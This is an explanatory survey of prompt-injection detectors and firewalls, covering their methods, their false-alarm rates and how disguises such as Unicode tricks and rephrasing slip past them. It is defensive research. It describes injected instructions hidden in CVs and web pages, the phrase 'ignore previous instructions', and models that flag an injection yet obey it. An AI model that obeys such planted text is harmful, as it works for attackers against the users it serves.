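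Language models are trained to continue text, which makes accurate copying harder. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted the injection and then invented an ending for the document, or repeated the text endlessly. An invented ending to a CV could be as misleading as the injection. The researchers added training examples that end abruptly, to teach the model to stop where the data stops, and a new marker for the end of the output.

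Agents often receive data in a strict format such as JSON, where a missing bracket makes the whole file unreadable. DataFilter therefore takes the file apart, cleans each name and value separately, and puts the file back together.

PromptArmor uses an LLM to check the text for an injection and quote any it finds. Ordinary software then searches for the quoted passage and deletes it. The search uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences between the quotation and the original. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor because its developers hadn't released the code. In their version, the LLM sometimes added an explanation of where the injection was, which interfered with the search until they instructed it to return only the injection.

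DataFilter writes out the whole document, so a longer document takes longer to clean, and a copying error can appear anywhere in it. PromptArmor's LLM writes only the suspect passage, and the rest of the document stays unchanged. But if the LLM quotes only part of an injection, the other part goes on to the main model.

### Testing what the text does to a model

An injection is useful to an attacker only if it influences the model, so some detectors ignore the wording and test for that influence directly.

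DataSentinel gives a separate model a dummy task with a known answer. The detector creates a random secret key of seven characters and tells the model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text. If the text is an ordinary CV, the model should repeat the key. If the text contains an injection, the model may follow that instead and leave out the key. In symbols, where *g* is the model's output, *s* the instruction containing the key *k*, and *x* the suspect text:

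*x* is contaminated if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* followed by *x*)

The test works best with a model that is easy to hijack. A model that resisted the injection would repeat the key, and the detector would pass a text that might still hijack the main model. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the test model to be easier to hijack, while still repeating the key when the text is clean. During training, they also simulated an attacker who tries to deceive both the test model and the main one. By default, the test model is Mistral-7B, which has no tools, so hijacking it does no harm.

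Liu and colleagues' detector checks whether text diverts a model from its task. This can fail when the attacker doesn't need to change the task. For example, a spammer who wants a spam filter to mislabel an advertisement can try to mislead the model about the message's content without giving it a different task. Liu and colleagues found their detector less effective in such cases. The detector can also wrongly flag a harmless instruction if it distracts a model that has been trained to be easily distracted.

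*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent twice to test whether its actions depend on the user's request. They should if the agent is doing what the user asked. An agent under an attacker's control acts on the injected instruction instead, and would do much the same if the user had asked for something else.

Recall the employee who asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page, where an instruction tells the assistant to send contract terms to an outside address. After the assistant has read the page, MELON proceeds as follows:

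1. The normal run continues with the employee's request, and the assistant proposes its next tool call. MELON holds the call before it takes effect.
2. In a second run, MELON replaces the employee's request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The assistant gets the same page.
3. MELON records any tool calls from the second run.
4. It turns the calls into short descriptions, converts these to embeddings and measures how similar they are. If a call in the normal run has a similarity above 0.8 to any recorded call, MELON raises an alarm and stops the agent.

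If both runs propose an email to the same outside address, the employee's request can't be the reason. If the page is harmless, the second run should produce no tool calls, so there is nothing to match.

MELON keeps the recorded calls from earlier steps because the two runs may reach the attacker's task at different times. The normal run may finish the employee's task first, while the second run starts on the attacker's task immediately. MELON also compares only the tool calls, not the assistant's text. When Zhu and colleagues compared the complete responses instead, the attack success rate on one set of attacks rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs can word their replies differently while making the same call.

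This focus on tool calls leaves a gap for attacks that need only a written answer, such as advice to buy something expensive. The researchers examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 73% were of this kind. The line in the CV is another example, since the attacker wants a favourable verdict and doesn't need a tool call.

MELON also raises false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow a document. If someone asks an assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, both runs will carry out the tasks and their tool calls will match. Zhu and colleagues found that all nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o were of this type, and they argue that such requests are real security risks. They may be right, but the user authorised the tasks, and users will dislike an assistant that refuses to work through a to-do list.

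The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model, but it can take place at the same time as the first, so the response time does not double. DataSentinel needs only one call to a fairly small model for each text. Zhu and colleagues left known-answer tests out of their comparison because they believe an attack may already have succeeded by the time such a test detects it. This objection applies if the key is part of the main model's own prompt. DataSentinel uses a separate model, so it can finish the test before the main model reads the text.

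### Measuring the model's attention

When a language model processes a token, it uses weights, called attention, to determine how much each token it has read so far contributes. The model calculates these weights in many parallel units called attention heads, which are arranged in layers. An injection in a document may draw attention away from the real instruction, and a detector with access to the attention weights can measure this.

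Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measure attention at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. For each head, they add up the attention on the developer's instruction and the attention on the data, then calculate the instruction's share:

ρ = attention on instruction / (attention on instruction + attention on data)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to the instruction to summarise the CV, 0.2 to the CV, and 0.2 to formatting markers. The markers don't count, so ρ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the hidden line shifts the head's attention to 0.2 on the instruction and 0.6 on the CV, ρ falls to 0.25. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would produce 1,024 of these ratios for each input.

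BASIS feeds the ratios into two linear probes, classifiers that multiply each ratio by a learned weight and add up the products. One probe estimates whether the input contains an injection, and the other estimates whether the model would follow it. The firewall rejects the input only if both probes return a positive result. A recruiter could therefore still get a summary of a CV with a hidden instruction that the model would have ignored, though many other detectors would block the CV.

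The ratios come from calculations the model already makes, so BASIS needs no extra LLM calls. But it does require labelled examples collected in advance, including a record of which attacks the model followed. A different model may follow different attacks, so the second probe would need new examples.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to sort inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the task, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with no relevant instruction. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which may reply with advice to use the active voice. A detector that only looks for instructions would flag this advice, even though it helps with the task.

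AlignSentinel measures how much each input token attends to each token of the higher-priority instruction, which is the user's request when the input is a tool's output and the system prompt when the input is a user's prompt. Jia and colleagues found that inputs conflicting with the higher-priority instruction attend to it less than other inputs do, and they trained a classifier on the attention pattern across all heads and layers.

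If a tool returns 500 tokens and the user's request has 50, there are 25,000 pairs of tokens, each with 1,024 attention values in the example model above. One version of AlignSentinel averages these values over all the pairs and classifies the resulting 1,024 numbers, which is quick. The other processes each pair with a small encoder before averaging. This takes more computation but keeps details that early averaging would lose, and it performed better in the researchers' tests.

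### Masking words at random

UniGuardian hides a few words in the prompt and measures how much the model's output changes. If those words were steering the model, hiding them should have an unusually large effect.

The model first answers the original prompt. UniGuardian then makes several copies of the prompt, randomly masks a few words in each, and gives the model each copy together with the original answer. The model calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each position in that answer. UniGuardian compares these logits with those from the original prompt and combines the differences into one score per copy.

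Suppose nine of ten copies have a score of 0.01, and the tenth, which hides part of an injection, has a score of 0.11. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the tenth score is (0.11 − 0.02) / 0.03 = 3 standard deviations above the mean. UniGuardian uses the highest such value as the prompt's suspicion score. If five copies had scores of 0.04 and five had 0.06, the average score would be higher, but the suspicion score would be only 1 because no copy stands out.

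Lin and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an important word in a harmless prompt can also have a large effect. For example, removing "French" from a request to translate a letter into French changes the request. Masking can also miss an attack that repeats itself, since hiding one part leaves another in place. The method therefore detects prompts in which a few words have an outsized influence, and these only partly overlap with injections.

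With ten copies, the model must process eleven rows instead of one. To limit the delay, UniGuardian can process all the rows together while the model writes its answer, reusing earlier calculations. The answer can then stream to the user during the check, but the user is briefly exposed to unchecked output, as with any filter that runs during streaming.

### What works in front of a closed model

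AlignSentinel and BASIS need the model's attention weights, UniGuardian needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, and the ControlNet firewall from Yao and colleagues looks for unusual activity inside the model. Many companies use closed models, which return text through a provider's API without exposing their internal calculations, so these companies' firewalls can't use any of the four methods on those models. The provider could run all four on its own servers.

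| Detector | What it needs | Can a firewall in front of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules, small classifiers, BrowseSafe-Guard | The incoming text | Yes |
| LLM judge, PromptArmor, DataSentinel | The incoming text and a separate LLM | Yes |
| DataFilter | The text, separated from the trusted instruction, and its own filter model | Yes, if it can tell the two apart |
| MELON | The agent's tool results and proposed tool calls | Only if it can hold the calls and run the agent again |
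| AlignSentinel, BASIS | Attention weights | No |
| UniGuardian | Logits for the whole vocabulary | No |

A customer could run an open model alongside the closed one and measure the open model's attention. This might reveal that a text contains an injection, but it would not reliably predict whether the closed model would follow the injection, because the probe would be predicting the open model's behaviour.

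MELON needs control over the agent but not access to the model's internals. A company that builds its own agent on a closed model can pause each tool call and start a second run. A proxy between employees and a public chat page can't do this because the provider runs the agent.

DataFilter is also harder to use in the browser. An application that calls a model through an API can label the user's request and the retrieved document separately. But when the claims handler pastes a customer's letter into a chat page and types a request above it, the firewall receives both as one piece of text, which then has to be split into request and letter.

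## How accurate are detectors on ordinary traffic?

Almost everything an injection detector reads is harmless, so even a detector that catches nearly every attack can be a nuisance if it flags a small share of ordinary pages. BrowseSafe++, the dataset from Chen and colleagues, allows a fairly realistic estimate of both missed attacks and false alarms, because most of its injections come from live websites and each attacked page has a clean copy for comparison.

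### Collecting injections from live websites

BrowseSafe++ is by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University. Perplexity operates browser agents, and the researchers started with pages that a deployed agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The finished dataset has 38,675 pairs of pages. Of these, 32,187 contain an injection from a production website, and the other 6,488 reuse injections from an earlier dataset called BrowseSafe.

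The researchers took all of the about 603,000 pages that the agent's LLM-based classifier had flagged. Adding the daily samples of pages that matched a regular expression brought the total to 1,152,315, or 1,092,957 without duplicates. The vote by three LLMs confirmed an injection on only 58,036 of these unique pages (5.3%).

That low share is some evidence of how detectors perform in real use. Even if the classifier had flagged all the confirmed pages and the regular expressions none, the vote would have confirmed only about a tenth of the classifier's flags. Most of those flags were probably false alarms, though the operator may have set the classifier to flag generously and the vote may have rejected some real injections.

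An LLM rewrote the private details, and human reviewers then inspected about 10% of the pages. The researchers put each page into four formats and dropped pairs if the injection did not survive in all four or the clean copy did not look benign.

The production part of BrowseSafe++ excludes any attack that evaded both the classifier and the regular expressions. About 96% of the injections in the dataset have an explicit style, and only 398 (1%) count as stealthy. Real attackers may rarely use subtle attacks, or the filters may mostly detect blunt ones, and there is no way to tell which from the dataset. High recall on BrowseSafe++ therefore mostly means high recall on attacks that an earlier filter had already detected.

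Each clean page is a rewritten copy of a page that contained an injection, so the clean pages aren't a random sample of the web. Detectors might raise more or fewer false alarms on a company's internal wiki.

The comparison also favours BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' own detector, because it was trained on pairs produced and labelled in the same way as the test pairs. Its competitors had only a written policy. If the policy and the labels disagree about a borderline page, a competitor that follows the policy is marked wrong.

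### Scores on HTML pages

The test set has 9,175 pairs, or 18,350 pages. Chen and colleagues report F1, accuracy (the share of all pages that the detector labels correctly) and the false-positive rate. Recall follows from these. Half of the test pages contain an attack, so accuracy is the average of the recall on attacked pages and the share of clean pages that pass:

accuracy = ½ × [recall + (1 − FPR)]

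recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + FPR

BrowseSafe-Guard's accuracy on HTML is 98.30% and its FPR is 1.35%, so its recall is 2 × 0.9830 − 1 + 0.0135 = 0.9795, or about 98%. The table gives the same calculation for four of the sixteen other models.

| Detector | F1 | FPR | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | about 80% |
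| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 66.92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | about 11% |

Recall is approximate for any model that left pages unanswered, as Opus 5.5 did, because attacks no longer made up exactly half of the pages it answered.

Haiku 4.5 catches as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard, but it also flags two-thirds of the clean pages. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly the same false positive rate as BrowseSafe-Guard because it flags few pages of any kind. A vendor could truthfully quote only the better number for either model, and the buyer would not learn that the detector is useless.

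Chen and colleagues also tested BrowseSafe-Guard at a stricter threshold. With equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, recall equals F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1), which gives these results:

| Format and threshold | FPR | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, standard | 1.35% | 98.0% |
| HTML, stricter | 0.83% | 97.2% |
| Markdown, standard | 7.40% | 93.8% |
| Markdown, stricter | 0.88% | 83.5% |

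The stricter threshold works well on HTML, where it removes more than a third of the false alarms and misses fewer than one extra attack in a hundred. On Markdown, a plainer format without most of the page's code, it removes almost nine in ten false alarms but misses about ten more attacks in every hundred. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, which differs between an agent that summarises news and one that can send money.

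The figures also depend on how the evaluator treats refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has a false positive rate of 6.53% on the HTML pages it assessed, but 23.57% if every refusal counts as a flag.

The prompt probably also affects how often a model flags clean pages. Claude Sonnet 5 checked that the clean pages were benign in every format while the dataset was being built. When used as a detector, presumably with a different prompt, it flagged 25.32% of the clean HTML pages in the test set.

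### One attack in a thousand pages

Half of the pages in the test set contain an attack, a much higher share than we would expect in ordinary browsing. If we assume one page in 1,000 contains an attack, a rate chosen to make the arithmetic easy, then 100,000 pages would include 100 with attacks and 99,900 clean ones.

If 100 of 100,000 pages contained attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of them (0.9795 × 100) and wrongly flag about 1,349 clean pages (0.0135 × 99,900). Its precision would be 98 / (98 + 1,349), or about 7%, so roughly 13 of every 14 alarms would be false.

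| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1,349 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14,306 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4,026 | 2% |

On the test set, where only half of the pages are clean, the same error rates give BrowseSafe-Guard a precision of almost 99%. In general, if π is the share of pages with an attack:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR]

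The detectors' ranking also changes. GPT-6 Astra has a better F1 than Opus 5.5 on the balanced test, but in this example Opus 5.5 has nearly three times the precision, though it misses about 16 more attacks. An organisation that picks a detector by its F1 on a balanced test may therefore choose the wrong one for its traffic.

At this attack rate, at least half of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than 98 of the 99,900 clean pages. That is a false positive rate of about 0.1%, roughly a fourteenth of its current false positive rate.

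For users, these false alarm rates add up over a task. If an agent reads 20 clean HTML pages to compare hotels, and false alarms on different pages are independent, it would encounter at least one false alarm 24% of the time with BrowseSafe-Guard and 95% of the time with Astra.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the firewall does next. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent that read pages as Markdown, and replaced each flagged page with a notice that it was blocked. The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. This drop of 6.64 percentage points is almost as large as the share of clean pages blocked, which suggests that the agent could seldom complete a task without the blocked page.

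The share of pages that contain attacks is uncertain and probably varies widely between settings. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for known injection phrases. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every real one.

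Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The search could miss non-English attacks, disguised attacks, and instructions inside images. The archive also has little material from behind login pages, and a site could show an injection only to AI agents while serving the archive's crawler a clean page.

An archive of the public web is also a poor guide to how often injections appear in an inbox that strangers can write to. If one message in 100 contained an injection and the error rates stayed the same, BrowseSafe-Guard's precision would be about 42%, which a security team could probably tolerate.

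### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Many false alarms come from text about prompt injection. In Common Crawl, the phrase list used by Khodayari and colleagues produced 27,860 matches, of which only 12,075 were injections. The same phrases appear in tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles. Google searched the same archive for well-known phrases and also found that most matches were benign, many of them in research papers and security articles. It used its Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text belonged to the document's narrative, then passed the matches to human reviewers.

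A phrase list can have a very low FPR. Khodayari and colleagues' list of 3,963 entries matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 were harmless. That is about one false alarm per 112,000 pages, far below BrowseSafe-Guard's one in 74. Almost half of the matching pages contained a real injection, even though injections were rare. The list's recall is unknown because the researchers checked only the pages it matched.

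A trained classifier can be worse than the phrase list at telling attacks from harmless text if it learns to react to single words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, attribute over-defence, the flagging of harmless text, to this reliance on single words. For example, ProtectAI's detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in code, having given the word "ignore" far more attention than the rest of the sentence.

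To measure over-defence, the researchers made a test set called NotInject. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of harmless prompts. A word that ranked much higher among the attacks became a candidate trigger word.
2. An LLM and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with injections, which left 113.
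3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around these words: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. The model checked the resulting 339 sentences for anything that might work as an injection, and people reviewed them by hand.

All 339 sentences are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. The table shows each detector's false alarms and the share of attacks it caught in two other test sets. InjecGuard is the earlier name of PIGuard, and Prompt Guard here is Meta's first version.

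| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard let through three of the 339 sentences. It also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts that had no deliberately chosen trigger words, so trigger words alone don't explain its false positives.

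Li and Liu compare the scores on NotInject with random guessing, which would be right half the time. This comparison isn't very informative, because a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged only one of the harmless sentences but missed more than seven in ten attacks.

Training on more varied attacks can also make over-defence worse. When the researchers added examples in formats such as email, CSV and HTML, the detector's recall rose from 70.17% to 75.95%, but the share of NotInject sentences it correctly passed fell from 75.22% to 64.31%.

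To fix this, they ran the trained detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing such tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. It then let through 87.32% of the NotInject sentences, and its recall rose slightly, to 77.39%. A more conventional method for removing such biases did almost as well on NotInject but cut recall by more than ten points.

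Newer models do much better on this test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two guard models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the NotInject sentences. A third, Granite, flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%).

These are general safety guardrails, though, which mainly screen for harmful content. A guardrail that doesn't screen for injections would also do well on NotInject, for the same reason Llama Guard 3 does. The score is useful only alongside the same model's recall on injections.

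NotInject consists of sentences written by an LLM, and Li and Liu warn that it may not represent specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. A hospital's messages, for example, might contain many harmless instructions to stop, ignore or override something. A hospital could better measure its own false-alarm rate by running the detector on a month of its own messages and counting the flags.

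### The same page in another format

Besides HTML and Markdown, an agent may read a page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, the structured description that a browser prepares for screen readers.

Chen and colleagues made sure that each injection was present in every format, but detectors' performance still varied by format. On Markdown, recall fell by 13.69 to 15.91 points for three types of attack: manipulating the agent's role, overriding its preferences and luring it with claims about available tools. It fell by only 4.17 points for attacks that explicitly tell the model to ignore previous instructions.

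A likely reason is that HTML shows where the text sits on the page. An instruction inside a comment or a hidden element looks suspicious whatever it says, but in Markdown it can look like an ordinary paragraph. An explicit command to ignore earlier instructions is suspicious because of its wording, which survives the conversion. If a firewall inspects a page only after the agent's software has simplified it, some of the best evidence may already be gone.

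Khodayari and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. The researchers caution that part of the apparent resistance with HTML came from failed runs, because HTML often exceeded a model's input limit and produced no usable answer. Of the HTML runs, 20.3% ended in an error.

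The rankings change between formats too. GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and a lower one on Markdown. GPT-5.4 nano has an F1 of 78.43 on its best text format but only 37.53 on screenshots, where it misses about three-quarters of the attacks. A detector's score on HTML is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be in a firewall that receives Markdown or images.

Different formats expose different attacks, so a firewall could check several and flag the page if any looks suspicious. For the open model GPT-OSS 20B, checking all three text formats this way raises recall to 87.68%, from 73.70% in its best single format.

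But checking more formats also gives each clean page more chances to set off an alarm. GPT-OSS wrongly flags 30.34% of clean pages as HTML, 14.84% as Markdown and 34.95% as accessibility trees. If the false alarms always fell on the same pages, the combined FPR would be 34.95%. If they never overlapped, it would be the sum of the three, 80.13%. If they were independent, it would be:

1 − (0.6966 × 0.8516 × 0.6505) ≈ 61%

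The true combined FPR is between 35% and 80%, and a firewall that blocks at least a third of clean pages is unusable whatever its recall. The same approach might work for a detector with a much lower FPR in each format. At its stricter thresholds, BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flags 0.83%, 0.88% and 1.24% of clean pages in the three text formats, so its combined FPR could not exceed 2.95%. That limit is still more than twice its standard FPR on HTML alone.

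### Flagged, then followed

Detection scores are also weak evidence of whether a model will obey an injection. Chen and colleagues tested models both as judges and as agents. The agents followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page when acting as a judge.

Models differed widely in how often they flagged an injection but still followed it. Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74% of the pages with valid results in both tests, Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, GPT-5.5 on 1.97%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. Llama 3.1 8B had a different problem. It missed the injection and then followed it on 18.95% of pages.

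Another LLM judged each run. It counted an injected instruction as "followed" if the model moved towards it at all, such as by adopting a requested tone or attempting a matching tool call, even if the attacker did not achieve the whole goal.

The models classified the page and performed the task in separate runs, so noticing the injection during the task might conceivably have helped them resist it. But Khodayari and colleagues found six runs in which the model pointed out the malicious instruction in its answer and complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

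Withholding every page that the model flagged would have kept the injection away from the agent in the 8,182 cases where it flagged the page, but not in the other 2,853, where it didn't. With Sonnet 5 judging Markdown pages, this would also have withheld 20.98% of the clean pages.

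## How can an attack change its wording and keep its effect?

When a firewall blocks an injection, the attacker can disguise it and try again, as long as the model still acts on the new version.

When a disguise changes only how the text is encoded or spelled, a filter can often restore the original words before it looks for an injection. This doesn't work against adversarial rephrasing, which changes the words themselves and leaves no original wording to restore.

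### When the filter and the model read different text

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, sometimes allows several ways to store text that looks the same. The "é" in "résumé" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. A regular expression written for one version will miss the other unless the programmer allowed for both.

Unicode also includes invisible characters, such as those that control text direction. Web pages and emails add their own encodings. In HTML, for example, "&amp;amp;" stands for "&amp;".

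A large model was trained on a lot of messy text and can often work out what an oddly encoded passage means. A small classifier may have seen much less of it, and its tokenizer may split the passage into unfamiliar pieces, so the classifier may miss an attack that the main model understands. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded six detectors of the time, in some cases with a 100% success rate.

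The remedy is canonicalisation, which converts text to one standard form before the filter inspects it:

1. The firewall decodes any encoding it recognises. The result may contain more encoded text, so it repeats this step until nothing changes or it reaches a set limit.
2. It normalises the Unicode, replacing equivalent characters with one standard version. Both ways of storing "résumé" become the same.
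3. It strips invisible characters that have no use in that setting.
4. It screens the result and passes exactly that text to the model.

If the firewall screens a cleaned copy but forwards the original, the model receives text that the firewall hasn't checked. The same happens if the application decodes the text again after the firewall approves it.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of LLM systems, recommends testing whether the filter's tokenizer and the model's tokenizer treat Unicode the same way. It also recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text, and raising an alert if cleaning removed control or formatting characters. Hundreds of invisible characters in an ordinary business letter would be suspicious, and a detector that reads only the cleaned text would miss them.

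### What cleaning can break

A firewall can't simply delete every character that seems invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 characters from Unicode's "control" and "format" categories, and only 130 had no visible effect. The rest included an Arabic number sign, which a firewall would erase if it deleted both categories. Invisibility also depends on context, according to the study, because some characters change the layout only in certain settings, such as right-to-left text.

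Other scripts rely on invisible characters too. Persian uses one to stop two letters from joining inside a word, so removing it produces a misspelling. Some family emoji are several emoji linked by invisible joiners, and removing the joiners splits the family into individual people.

Cleaning the input can do more serious damage to computer code. Stripping all control characters would remove tabs and line breaks, which are part of a program's meaning in Python. Some forms of Unicode normalisation also turn superscripts into ordinary digits, which changes 2⁵ (32) into 25. If an engineer pasted in a file and asked the model to look for hidden characters, the firewall would already have removed them.

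The firewall therefore needs different rules for different material. It could clean a CV thoroughly but preserve tabs and line breaks in code. *Unvalidated Trust* suggests requiring approval under a policy for risky characters near code or database queries, with a log of everything the cleaning removed or replaced.

Misspellings are harder to undo because no standard lists them all. Spelling correction is guesswork, and it may wrongly change a surname or variable name. Models can also decode some encodings without help, so a firewall's list of decoders will never be complete. Text disguised in these ways tends to look strange, which a firewall can treat as a warning sign, but a well-written rephrasing can look normal.

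### Sentences have no standard form

Normalisation works on "résumé" because Unicode specifies which sequences of characters are equivalent, but nobody has a similar list for sentences. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that natural language can express the same goal in a great many ways. A ten-word sentence with three choices for each word has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, before anyone changes the word order or splits the sentence in two. Many would be clumsy and some would have no effect on the model, but the attacker needs only one that works.

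A firewall could use another LLM to rewrite every document in plain, standard language, but a faithful rewrite would keep the document's instructions, including any malicious ones, because they are part of its content. To remove only the malicious instructions, the second LLM would have to recognise them, which is the firewall's original problem.

Rewording is especially effective against a classifier that has learned only the typical phrasing of known attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let φ(*x*) be a surface feature of text *x*, such as the presence of a certain word, and let *z* be the label "attack" or "benign". The paper expects a classifier to rely on the surface feature when:

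*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

This can't be literally true if the labels correctly reflect intent, because nothing could then predict the label better than intent. A more plausible explanation is that a familiar phrase predicts the label almost as well and is much easier to learn.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Li and colleagues tested five detectors on harmless prompts to find out how much the detectors depend on such cues. They used the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words each, first with the trigger words and then without them. They also tested the detectors on nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from two other collections.

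| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Trigger-word sentences flagged | Same sentences without trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison, because the ordinary prompts may differ in more than the trigger words. Deleting the trigger words reduced ProtectAI's false alarms from about 61 sentences to 27, and Prompt Guard 2's from 13 to 2. Deleting three words can also change a sentence's meaning or leave it ungrammatical, so even this comparison is imperfect.

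Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. The closest figure is for Lakera Guard, whose false refusal rate rose from 9.1% to 58.5%, but that comparison uses different texts and three trigger words per sentence. When they deleted the trigger words from the same sentences, the rate changed by at most about 30 percentage points.

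Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the sentences without their trigger words, so something else must have caused most of its false alarms. Its result is also hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's earlier test, in which it flagged 12.4% of all 339 NotInject sentences, or about 42. Here it flagged about 66 in a third of that set. Lakera Guard is a commercial service, so its model or settings may have changed between the tests.

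FMOPS and Deepset flagged about two-thirds of the ordinary prompts. They would be unusable in most firewalls, with or without trigger words.

Li and colleagues found another shortcut in models trained to resist injections. Attack examples often put the malicious instruction after the legitimate one, so a model might learn to distrust whatever comes later. To test this, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless multiple-choice questions in the same prompt. Both came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

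| Version of Mistral | No answer to question 1 | No answer to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| After StruQ training | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| After SecAlign training | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The researchers call these missing answers "refusals", but they count every response from which they could not extract an answer. Some of those responses may have been incomplete or badly formatted.

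After StruQ training, Llama 3 similarly left the second question unanswered in 90% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate data field. StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore instructions in that field, so the model was arguably behaving as its developers intended. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the user's instruction, so Mistral should have answered both.

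### Mild wording and low scores

These experiments show that detectors react to surface cues in harmless text, but not whether the same detectors miss attacks that lack those cues. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this by running real injections through ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then used that threshold for every other test. In two of the tests, the injected instructions came at the end of emails and tables. One test had 60 injections that inserted openly harmful content, such as scams. The other had 150 injections that used milder wording to change the form of the model's answer, such as its language.

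All three detectors passed milder injections with high confidence. Across all the tests, the attacks that a detector missed had an average score of 0.01 or less, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would catch few of them. The low average may partly reflect the choice of threshold, though, because if a threshold was already very low, any attack below it must have had a very low score.

In another experiment, Biswas varied an instruction's wording and position separately. The detectors responded to harmful content, but they did not reliably score an instruction higher when it was inside a document. This is a serious weakness because a request that is legitimate in the user's prompt may be an injection in a retrieved document.

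Biswas also ran the injections on two small open models, and the detectors had failed to flag most of the injections that worked.

An overall average can hide this kind of failure. On the test with openly harmful injections, Prompt Guard 2's calibration error, the gap between its scores and the actual share of attacks, was only 0.062 across all 838 texts because 778 of them were harmless. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.907, which means that their average score was only about 0.09. Harmful wording inside a document was evidently not enough to get a high score from Prompt Guard 2 either.

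### How many tries does an attacker need?

Let *E* be the set of all texts that achieve a particular malicious goal on the model, and let *F* be the set of texts that the detector flags. The defender needs every text in *E* to be in *F*:

*E* ⊆ *F*

The attacker needs only one text that is in *E* but not in *F*. Flagging every text would prevent this but make the firewall useless, so *F* must also contain as few harmless texts as possible.

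Even 100% recall on a test set wouldn't show that *E* ⊆ *F*, because the test set contains only some of the texts in *E*.

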